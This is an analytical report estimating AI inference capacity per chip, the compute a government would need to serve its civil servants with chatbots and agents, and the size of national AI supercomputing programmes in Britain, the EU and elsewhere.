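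The GB300 does much better on a different benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, which counts how many coding agents a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. According to NVIDIA, the requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with an average of about 27,000, and the simulated agents pause for a second or so whenever they use a tool. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200, a late member of the H100's generation, ran 1.4. The GB300 has therefore served one agent in one test and 57 in another, but the tests used different models, text lengths and speed targets.

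### Comparing chips by what they can serve

A GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of an H100, so H100-equivalents cannot explain results like these. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes comparing chips by an Inference Performance Index. The figure of 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run agents comes from this index.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in a fixed agent task. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that each request comes with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and whether the chip can calculate in low precision. By this estimate, a GB300 can serve about as many requests at once as 25 H100s or 8 H200s.

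Much of the difference comes from memory, as a calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows. A cache of 262,000 tokens takes 9.2 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and after loading the model it has room for 15 such caches, about two per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and room for about 2,200, or 30 per chip. Memory size alone therefore makes a 16-fold difference in the number of caches per chip. Scores for the H100 and H200 also suggest that memory matters. The two chips have equal arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory and scores three times as high. The links between chips matter too. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores 1.9 times as high as a B300, a chip of the same generation, in an eight-chip server.

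The number of chips a country needs can differ tenfold depending on how their performance is measured. Ten thousand H100s equal about 4,000 GB300s by peak 8-bit speed, but about 400, or fewer than six racks, for running agents.

But the index describes only one kind of work. For short requests in large batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the GB300's advantage should lie between the 2.5-fold gap in 8-bit speed and the nearly eightfold gap between its 4-bit speed and the H100's 8-bit speed. Old H100s could still work well for a ministry that wants a chatbot for ordinary questions. The index also leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure.

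Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for running agents. The 90% interval for the growth in total inference capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, and Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. On the index, Vera Rubin is only about 2.2 times as good as the GB300, far below the 28-fold difference in Nvidia's test.

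### World supply and demand

A country can rent inference capacity it does not build only if the world has enough to spare. If all the Blackwell racks in the world at the end of 2025 ran only Kimi K2.6, they would produce the 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second shown in the table above. These racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Blackwell racks running a trillion-parameter model could have met demand across all providers, at least for short and medium requests. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its services. Most of those are probably input, and at eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million are output. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers together process about four times as many tokens as Google.

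Coding agents could use much more. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and nearly half of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If nearly half of the world's software engineers each used as many tokens as Meta's average employee or Apple's spending limit allows, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. At 128,000 input tokens per request, the top of that range is eight times what the Blackwell racks could supply.

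The upper figure applies one rich company's spending limit to programmers everywhere, so it should not be read as a forecast. The lower figure for supply is too pessimistic because it leaves out cache reuse. The growth rates are a better argument for a shortage. Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples every year. However, nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing these tokens are. If a growing share of the traffic goes to small models, demand for chips is growing more slowly than the token counts suggest.

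Epoch AI concludes that prices for large models will rise and that everyday users will move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to soon match today's best. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at other times. A civil service that rents its AI would be using it during those peak hours.

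## How much compute would a government need to run AI for its own services?

Two racks of Nvidia GB200 chips could run an ordinary AI assistant for 500,000 office staff, roughly the size of the British civil service. If the same people used AI agents as heavily as Meta's employees did in early 2026, the government would need about 280 racks, or some 20,000 chips. Even the two-rack estimate is based on far heavier use than civil servants make of their assistants today.

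### From staff to racks

The number of racks depends on how much text the staff ask for and how bunched their requests are:

racks = staff × requests per day × output tokens per request ÷ seconds in the working day × peak factor × spare capacity ÷ output tokens per second per rack

The peak factor allows for busy periods. A factor of two means that requests arrive twice as fast in the busiest part of the day as on average. Spare capacity covers racks that are broken or under maintenance, and both examples below leave it out at first. The number of input tokens per request does not appear in the formula, but it largely determines the last term. Epoch AI estimates that a rack running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens per second if each request contains 8,000 input tokens, and about 125,000 if each contains 25,000.

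Suppose that each of the 500,000 people sends 20 requests in an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds), with 8,000 tokens of input, or a dozen pages of text, and 1,000 tokens of output. With a twofold peak, the system has to write:

500,000 × 20 × 1,000 ÷ 28,800 × 2 ≈ 694,000 tokens per second

That takes 1.7 racks, so the government has to buy two.

For the heavy case, Epoch AI provides a starting point with its estimate that the average Meta employee used about a million output tokens a day, in requests with 25,000 input tokens. For 500,000 such people the sum is:

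500,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 28,800 × 2 ≈ 34.7 million tokens per second

| | Ordinary requests | Agent use |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per person per day | 20,000 | 1 million |
| Input tokens per request | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Output tokens per second at the peak | 694,000 | 34.7 million |
| Output tokens per second per rack | 400,000 | 125,000 |
| Racks, before spares | 2 | 278 |
| Chips | 144 | 20,000 |
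| IT power | 0.3 MW | 42 MW |

Before rounding, the two cases differ by a factor of 160, because Meta's employees get 50 times as many tokens each and their longer requests cut each rack's output by a factor of 3.2. The number of staff, the length of the day and the peak are the same in both cases. A million tokens a day is one 1,000-token request every 29 seconds throughout the working day. Nobody could type requests that fast, so usage this high must come from agents.

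Throughput is the least certain input. If each chip generated only 255 tokens per second, the rate SemiAnalysis measured with a larger model on a B200, the ordinary case would take about 2,700 chips instead of 144. Those chips would still draw less than 6 megawatts.

### How much civil servants use AI

Twenty requests a day is a generous assumption. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Britain's Department for Business and Trade in 2024 and 2025, users averaged 1.14 actions a day over the 63 working days of usage data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

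Other governments publish cumulative totals, which give a rough daily rate. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI platform for soldiers and civilian staff, in December 2025. By late May it had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user over about 110 working days, or 0.4 per working day. But many users joined late, because the Pentagon had only 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). If they joined at a steady pace, the average user had access for about half the period, and the rate doubles to about 0.8.

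Singapore's AI assistant, Pair, has been open to all public officers since the third quarter of 2023. Civic Tech Guide's *Pair Chat* (2025) reports 36.4 million messages and 108,755 users by May 2025, an average of 335 messages per user over about 440 working days.

| Assistant | Requests per user per working day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, British business department | 1.1 | Usage logs |
| GenAI.mil, United States | 0.4 to 0.8 | Total prompts; higher figure if users joined steadily |
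| Pair, Singapore | 0.8 to 1.5 | Total messages; higher figure if users joined steadily |

French evidence points the same way. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, distributed 10,000 licences for an assistant based on models from the French company Mistral between December 2025 and June 2026. In DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an official evaluation, half of the respondents said they used it at least once a week. Respondents were unusually senior and experienced with such tools (86% belonged to the public service's senior grade and only a fifth were new to the tools), so other staff might use the assistant less. In 71% of uses, respondents had it produce something such as a draft or a summary, which takes more output than a short factual answer.

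If 500,000 people each made one request a day, they would need less than a tenth of a rack at the peak. At that level of use, the model's size matters more than the number of users. Kimi K2.6 needs half a terabyte of memory, so even a ministry with a few hundred users needs at least one eight-chip server to run it.

A shared service for French universities provides a check on the ordinary case, because its organisers have disclosed the hardware. CSIESR's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), a presentation to university IT directors, reports that 81 institutions have bought into the service. The average institution paid €4,000 and got 67 chat accounts, plus a million tokens a day for its own software. The service has about 5,400 chat accounts and runs on two H200s and four H100s at two sites, or about 900 accounts per chip. At that ratio, 500,000 staff would need about 560 chips of the H100's generation.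 The two GB200 racks in the ordinary case are equivalent to 364 H100s, which is close given how different the two methods are.

The agreement may be partly luck, since the number of accounts is a poor guide to how much their owners write. Amue, the agency that coordinates the trial, reports in its briefing *MISTRAL ESR* (2026) that each share comes with an initial limit of 150,000 tokens a day for the universities' own software. The limit reflects the hardware installed, and Amue planned to adjust the limit as it learned how much people used. One aim of the trial is to find out how much hardware it would take to equip all university staff, and perhaps students.

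### What spending reveals

A count of requests does not measure their length. Someone who uploads a 200-page report and asks one question uses more compute than a colleague who sends ten short messages. Spending reflects both the number of requests and their length.

*Pair* (2026), a report card from Open Government Products, the Singaporean agency that develops the assistant, puts the assistant's infrastructure cost at $2.25 million for the third quarter, with 94,559 monthly active users. That is $7.90 per active user per month, or about 38 cents per working day. By Epoch AI's figures for Apple, $300 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, with 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. At those rates, 38 cents buys between 6,000 and 32,000 output tokens. The ordinary case assumes 20,000, which is within this range, so it may be less generous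 than the number of messages suggests. But the infrastructure cost also includes storage and search, and if the figures are in Singapore dollars, the range is about a quarter lower.

Pair's infrastructure costs rose by 49% in one quarter while the number of active users fell by 4%. Part of the increase may come from two features added that quarter, web search and a connection to officers' SharePoint files, which both add text to a request before the model processes it.

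France expects to pay much less. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government extended its assistant to about a million of the 2.6 million state employees, at an estimated cost of €700,000, or about 70 cents per person, including access to Mistral's models. Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) records that the economy and finance ministry alone set aside up to €129,849 for its part in the trial. The government must be expecting very light use, or else the €700,000 leaves out much of the hardware.

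Light use can still be worthwhile. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a quarter of the British civil servants who answered an annual staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week.

AI services for the public could add users quickly, but so far they are small. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots of a British government chatbot. If ten million citizens each asked one question a day, they would send as many requests as the 500,000 staff in the ordinary case. They would need about two more racks if their questions were as long as the staff's and arrived during office hours.

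### Is Meta's use a sensible guide?

Governments are adopting AI agents too. Singapore is preparing to give them to around 150,000 public officers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*, and Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). However, an agent that checks a mailbox once a day uses very little compute, so the number of agents is a very poor guide to how much compute a government needs.

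Meta's total of 60 trillion tokens in 30 days comes from a dashboard that one employee built to rank colleagues by token use. That is 23.5 million tokens per person per day, nearly all of them input. At 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, about 900,000 are output, which Epoch AI rounds to a million. Counting only working days raises daily output to about 1.3 million tokens per person, and at that rate the government in the example would need about 350 racks.

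Token use varied widely between employees. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that the top user used 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average, and that some people left agents running for hours just to climb the ranking. The 30-day total later reached 73.7 trillion tokens before the dashboard closed, according to The State of AI. In June, Meta told staff it would introduce token budgets and limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

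Meta's figure comes from a company with many programmers, where staff compete to use more AI and have no spending limit yet. A government also employs programmers and analysts, but they are a small part of its staff. If one person in ten used agents at Meta's rate and everyone else sent 20 ordinary requests, 30 racks would be enough. That seems a more plausible planning figure for the next few years than 278, though one in ten is only a guess.

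### Caching, scheduling and smaller models

Even if everybody used agents as heavily as people at Meta do, a government might need fewer than 278 racks, because the estimate leaves out prompt caching, the reuse of results from an agent's earlier requests.

Epoch AI's formulas can be scaled to estimate the saving. At peak speed, a GB200 rack takes about 5 milliseconds to read a request with 25,000 input tokens and 1.3 milliseconds to write the answer, or 6.3 in total. If the cache supplies 80% of the input, as Epoch AI assumes when it converts Apple's spending limit into tokens, reading takes about 1.5 milliseconds. Reading time falls by less than 80% because attention still has to compare every new token with all the cached ones. The whole request then takes 2.8 milliseconds, which reduces the number of racks needed from 278 to about 120. This assumes that memory is fast enough not to slow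 the processors, which probably requires speculative decoding as well.

Timing makes an even bigger difference. Agents can work at night, when few people are waiting for answers. If a government could spread the agents' work evenly over 24 hours, 46 racks could handle the same daily total. Some of the work cannot wait, so the real saving would be smaller.

Using a more capable model can raise the estimate, while sending easy requests to a small model can lower it. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in August 2025, but 8 points below GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Kimi's developer charges roughly what the service costs. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 takes almost four times as many resources to run, and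 using a model of that class for all staff requests would take about 1,000 racks.

| Change to the agent case | Racks |
|---|---|
| None | 278 |
| Cache supplies 80% of the input | 120 |
| 80% of the work goes to a model that costs a tenth as much to run | 78 |
| Work spread evenly over 24 hours | 46 |
| One in ten staff use agents | 30 |
| A model as expensive to run as GPT-5.5 | 1,040 |

Some of these savings combine, so a government that used both caching and a small model for routine work would need fewer racks than either row shows, though probably more than multiplying the two savings would suggest. No single number of chips per civil servant can therefore stay right for long. A government that buys enough hardware for the heavy case before measuring its own use risks leaving most of it idle.

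### What a managed service adds

The formula gives the amount of hardware needed to answer requests when everything works. A managed inference service needs more, because its operator is responsible for capacity, security and uptime for many organisations.

The most expensive addition is usually a second site. If each of two sites can carry the full peak alone, the ordinary case goes from two racks to four and the agent case from 278 to 556. For the agent case, three sites that can each carry half the peak are cheaper, since any two are enough and the total is 417 racks. A government could also split the 278 racks between two sites and accept slower service in an emergency. The estimate allows for a peak of twice the average, so if one site failed, the other could still handle average demand, and less urgent agent work could wait.

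A government needs separate machines for work at different security levels. Singapore has cleared Pair for documents up to a level called Restricted / Sensitive Normal, according to GovTech Singapore (2025). Officers whose devices are cut off from the internet could not use it, so the developers built them another assistant that works by email. That assistant had 1,100 users in early 2024, according to Open Government Products. For its trial, France rented dedicated infrastructure from the cloud company Outscale under SecNumCloud, the state's security certification for cloud services. Britain's business department has its own assistant, DBT Assist, which it adapted over two years for staff who handle material marked Official Sensitive. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how it grew out of Redbox, an assistant from a central government team, which retired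 the original code in December 2025.

For small services, keeping security levels on separate hardware can add more racks than the demand itself requires. Suppose that 80% of the ordinary requests belong to the lowest security level, 15% to a middle one and 5% to the highest, and that no two levels may share a rack. Each site then needs two racks for the lowest level and one for each of the others, which makes eight racks across two sites for a demand of 1.7 racks. The same rule would add only a rack or two per site to the agent case. A government could put the highest level on an eight-chip server instead of a full rack, but it would still need one at each site.

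Users also want a choice of models. Fortune (2026) reports that GenAI.mil began with a special version of Google's Gemini, and that by September 2026 it had 1.7 million users and the Pentagon was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The French universities' service offers five open-weight models and Mistral's proprietary one. Six models the size of Kimi K2.6 would fit in a GB200 rack, taking up 3 of its 13.4 terabytes of memory, but dividing the traffic between them makes the batches smaller and less efficient. Operators also need room to run an old and a new model side by side while users switch over.

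The universities chose to distribute their service over several data centres. Their presentation CSIESR (2026) acknowledges that one very large data centre with one very large model would perform better, but questions whether anybody needs it. With several small sites, the service can survive a local failure and use hardware that universities already own, but batching is less efficient and there are more places to maintain.

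Staff costs are modest, at least for a service that rents its models. Pair's eight contributors accounted for 11% of its cost in the third quarter, compared with 76% for infrastructure. A government with its own servers would also have to pay people to replace failed parts, install security updates and keep the service running at night.

Pooling avoids much of this duplication. *AI and the public administration* (2026), by the French inspectorate IGAS, found that state funding for AI was low by the standards of large companies and badly coordinated. From 2023 to 2025, DINUM committed €8.7 million, ministries €26.2 million and the employment agency €18.7 million. The report recommends secure general-purpose tools for all officials, partly to stop them from using unapproved ones.

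### Britain's estimate from the top down

Britain's science ministry, DSIT, reports in its 2025 evidence annex that public sector demand for compute could reach 0.2 gigawatts of IT power by 2030, "primarily driven by inference in healthcare uses". It also gives the increase as an extra 420 exaFLOP/s and as a rise of up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030 in a high-demand scenario. McKinsey made the projections, and DSIT calls them preliminary.

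McKinsey estimated power demand from spending rather than from counts of staff or requests. For private firms, it estimated how widely each industry would adopt generative AI and how much compute typical uses would need, and used these to work out how much the firms would spend. It then divided that spending by the operating cost per watt to get power. For public services, healthcare and defence, it used a similar method and added general efficiency gains from automation and research.

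The 0.2 gigawatt estimate is therefore a spending forecast converted into watts. DSIT does not state which cost per watt McKinsey used for the public sector. At the £9.50 per watt a year that the same annex gives for London, 0.2 gigawatts corresponds to £1.9 billion a year. If the public sector is unlikely to spend that much on AI, the estimate is doubtful too.

The 22-fold rise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the annex, where public sector demand only doubles in the medium scenario, from 0.1 gigawatts in 2025 to 0.2 in 2030. If a 22-fold rise adds 420 exaFLOP/s, demand must start at 20 exaFLOP/s. The two public supercomputers for AI research, Isambard-AI and Dawn, have almost exactly that capacity, so McKinsey or DSIT probably used existing supply to measure existing demand.

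DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits the government to expanding the AI Research Resource, which includes the two machines, twentyfold from 21 to 420 exaFLOP/s by 2030. According to the annex, the forecast surge in public sector demand "underpins" this target.

In H100s, 420 exaFLOP/s can mean two different things:

| Peak 8-bit speed per H100 | H100s for 420 exaFLOP/s | IT power |
|---|---|---|
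| 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, with sparsity | 106,000 | 154 MW |
| 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, without sparsity | 212,000 | 308 MW |

*UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial website that tracks the target, uses the higher speed per chip, while the demand forecast seems to use the lower one. DSIT assumes that a gigawatt runs about a million high-end chips. It equates 6.1 gigawatts of private demand with 12,000 exaFLOP/s, or almost 2,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip. On the same assumptions, 0.2 gigawatts would run about 200,000 chips. That is too little power for 200,000 H100s, because DSIT's allowance of 1,000 watts per chip leaves nothing for the rest of the server. Newer chips could provide that much compute, since 0.2 gigawatts can run about 96,000 GB200s, equivalent to 242,000 H100s.

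The existing 21 exaFLOP/s figure, by contrast, almost certainly includes the speedup from sparsity. DSIT puts the two supercomputers' power at less than 0.01 gigawatts, enough for at most 6,900 H100s, which would provide under 14 exaFLOP/s without sparsity. If the government measures the expanded resource the same way, it can meet its target with 106,000 H100e, half of what the forecast demand would require.

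Whether the public sector needs 0.2 gigawatts depends on what it does with AI. Ordinary chatbot requests from 500,000 staff need only 0.3 megawatts. Agents could need the full amount if 2.4 million public employees used them on Meta's scale. Healthcare might add a great deal through image analysis, patient monitoring and genomics, but the annex does not break its total down by service. In one of the annex's examples, researchers trained RETFound, a model that detects eye disease, in a month on only 8 to 16 A100 chips, although they had to shrink the images to fit. The annex also attributes the public sector's needs to modelling and simulation, which are mostly scientific work and would not run on a service designed for chatbots.

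The expanded resource will mainly serve researchers. The roadmap allocates part of its capacity to general projects by academic, public and industrial users, part to scientific research on national priorities, and part to two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. Public bodies can apply for capacity to experiment and develop new services, but none of these parts is reserved for daily requests from hospitals or ministries.

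## How much compute do national programmes have?

National AI computers in operation typically have hundreds or thousands of chips, and the largest in the EU has about 25,000. A frontier training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 330,000 H100 equivalents. Most of the programmes that come near that number are still planned.

Official announcements can describe planned machines as already deployed. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) included France's Alice Recoque among the supercomputers that EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys them, had "already deployed". Nearly four months later, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) described preparations for the same machine's arrival in 2027.

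### Operating and announced capacity

The figures below for Poland, Abu Dhabi and SK Telecom come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The last two rows, which are based on projects that Leicht discussed in 2025, are the least certain.

| Status | Programme and owner or operator | Date | Chips | H100e | IT power | Cost |
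|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Isambard-AI, UK (University of Bristol) | July 2025 | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | Under 10 MW, with Dawn | £225 million |
| Operating | Dawn, UK (University of Cambridge) | July 2025 | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | Not stated | See above | Not stated |
| Operating | Zenith, UK (University of Cambridge) | August 2026 | About 1,150 AMD MI355X | 2,900 | Not stated | At least £36 million |
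| Operating | Largest EU "AI factory", probably JUPITER in Germany (EuroHPC JU) | By 2026 | About 25,000 | 25,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Operating | Helios, Poland (Cyfronet) | 2024 | 464 Nvidia GH200 and H100 | 460 | 0.3 MW | Not stated |
| Operating | Abu Dhabi government cloud (run by Oracle) | By 2026 | Over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 | 8 MW | $3.54 billion |
| Operating | SK Telecom's chips for a state-backed model, South Korea | By 2026 | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 | 1,500 | 2 MW | Not disclosed |
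| Announced | AI Research Resource, UK (government) | 2030 | Not stated | 106,000–212,000 | 154–308 MW | Over £1 billion |
| Announced | EU gigafactories, first phase (industry consortia) | 2028 | Not stated | At least 220,000 | 180–320 MW | Part of the sum below |
| Announced | EU gigafactories, full size (industry consortia) | 2029 or later | Not stated | At least 600,000 | 500–870 MW | About €30 billion |
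| Projected | Emirati chip purchases (G42) | End of 2026, at best | Not stated | 2 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Proposed | Data centre in South Korea | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5–3.6 million | 3 GW, if IT power | Not stated |

The power figures for Abu Dhabi, SK Telecom and the EU are estimates based on how much power H100s and GB200s draw. The South Korean range is an estimate of how many chips 3 gigawatts could run. Its lower end assumes that the chips are H100s and that the 3 gigawatts includes cooling.

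The table leaves out India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Switzerland, so it is not a ranking. CNAS describes Japan as one of the world's two largest investors, and DSIT lists Canada among the countries that have committed billions of dollars to public compute.

A national programme does not always own its chips. The South Korean government funded SK Telecom's model, A.X K1, but the company procured the chips itself. The model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3's.

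### Britain's machines

Britain's AI Research Resource opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn. Neither had added any chips by April 2026, when the minister Kanishka Narayan gave their chip counts in a parliamentary answer (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The OECD identifies Dawn's chips as Intel Max 1550s.

The official starting capacity for both machines, 21 exaFLOP/s, looks like Isambard-AI alone. Each GH200 contains a chip of the H100's generation, and at the speed with sparsity the sum is:

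5,448 × 3,958 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 21.6 exaFLOP/s

That leaves nothing for Dawn. It also supports the lower reading of the 2030 target, 106,000 H100e.

The first addition was Zenith in Cambridge. In January 2026 the government promised £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold, as early as spring (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). Early users got access in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. In October the research funder UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on its page for new applicants, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

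Zenith's size has to be estimated from a ranking of supercomputers. TOP500 (2026) lists a Cambridge system with 156,672 cores. If it counts each of the 256 computing units on an AMD chip as a core, as it usually does, the system has 72 servers with eight chips each, or 576 chips. Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new TOP500 systems* reports that Zenith includes two systems, ranked 67th and 68th, so they are probably the same size. Each chip performs about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, according to HotHardware's *Dell Announces PowerEdge AI Servers Fueled By AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs*. That is about 2.5 H100e per chip, or roughly 2,900 H100e for the two systems together.

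With Isambard-AI, that makes about 8,300 H100e, or 8% of even the lower target for 2030.

Much of the rest may come from a £750 million AI supercomputer that the government announced in June 2026 and plans to switch on in 2030. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes a machine that mixes established processors with new types, some of them British, but gives no chip count. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per H100e, and at that price £750 million would buy about 18,000 H100e. If the computing power a pound buys grows 1.35-fold each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for dollars, the budget would buy about 80,000 H100e in 2030, which would bring the lower target within reach. These estimates are rough because £400 million of the budget is for specialised chips, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, and some of those will be new designs for inference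 with no price history.

A second British supercomputer has the same price as the first and is easily confused with it. The second is the next national machine for general science and is not part of the AI Research Resource. UKRI owns it, and the University of Edinburgh will host it. Builders broke ground in June 2026 and should finish the site in autumn 2027 (EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026)).

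### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan for three to five "AI gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips each, at a cost of €20 billion. By that summer it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025).

The plan now has more sites, most of them smaller. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides for bidders, divides them into two lots and two phases:

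| | Sites | H100e per site, first phase | H100e per site, full size | EU money per site, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | 25,000 | 75,000 | €100 million + €400 million |
| Large | 3 | 40,000 | 100,000 | €200 million + €800 million |
| All seven together | 7 | 220,000 | 600,000 | €1 billion + €4 billion in total |

All the chip numbers are minimums. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the published tender of 30 July 2026 kept the full-size minimums. The numbers come from a rule described in Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*, which says a medium site must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has today, and then triple that number. The 25,000 in the first table is based on this rule.

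The expected investment is about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from companies (DW (2026)). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the €30 billion figure for the seven sites in November and put the total cost of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂* (2026).

Very little of this money is certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU commits to buying computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction. Its contribution is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must contribute at least as much. The operators must therefore finance everything in advance. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, but the €4 billion for the second depends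 on its post-2027 budget, which it has not yet adopted. If that money does not arrive, a site could stop at 25,000 or 40,000 H100e.

The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories is already slipping. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by October is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since consortia raising billions tend to bid at the last moment. In November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Bidders for the large sites then got until 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria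 para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that consortia around Telefónica, around Orange and Iliad, and around Telia and Nokia are preparing bids, and that Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics. If EuroHPC JU picks the winners in the first half of 2027 and they take the permitted 18 months, the first phase will be running by late 2028. The expansion may take another year. Leicht expected European sites to come online in early 2027, but nobody has started building one.

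### What a 100-day run on each would yield

The reference run puts these machines on one scale. It assumes that a single project gets the whole machine.

| Machine or programme | H100e | Training compute in a reference run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Largest EU AI factory | 25,000 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Large EU gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
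| Large EU gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| AI Research Resource, 2030 target | 106,000–212,000 | 3.2–6.4 × 10^26 |
| All seven EU gigafactories, full size | 600,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for comparison | 1.5 million | 4.5 × 10^27 |

Isambard-AI could train a model above the EU's regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a 10^27 FLOP run would take it 17 years. Colossus 2, a single company's site, has 275 times the capacity of Isambard-AI and two and a half times that of the EU's full programme.

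The generation of chips can considerably change how much compute a gigafactory provides. With 100,000 GB200s instead of H100s, a large site would yield 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 plan promised 100,000 "AI chips" without naming a type, so either figure was possible. Under the June slides, the lower figure applies, because they count in H100 equivalents and score each type of chip by its performance. By that count, about 40,000 GB200s would be enough for a large site, and they would draw 83 megawatts of IT power instead of the 145 that 100,000 H100s need.

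Bidders may well exceed the minimums, because the tender gives points for the number of chips, adjusted for performance, and the budget leaves some room. Thirty billion euros for 600,000 H100e is €50,000 each, roughly what Britain paid for Isambard-AI in 2025. Zenith already cost less, at £12,000 to £25,000 per H100e, depending on whether its £36 million paid for both systems or only one. However, the price of Isambard-AI may include more of the building.

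### What sharing does to these figures

No single project gets the whole of Isambard-AI for 100 days. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that about 4,000 people used the machine for around 1,000 projects in its first year. It can supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year, so the average project had no more than 48,000. That equals 20 chips running for 100 days and yields about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half a percent of the figure in the table.

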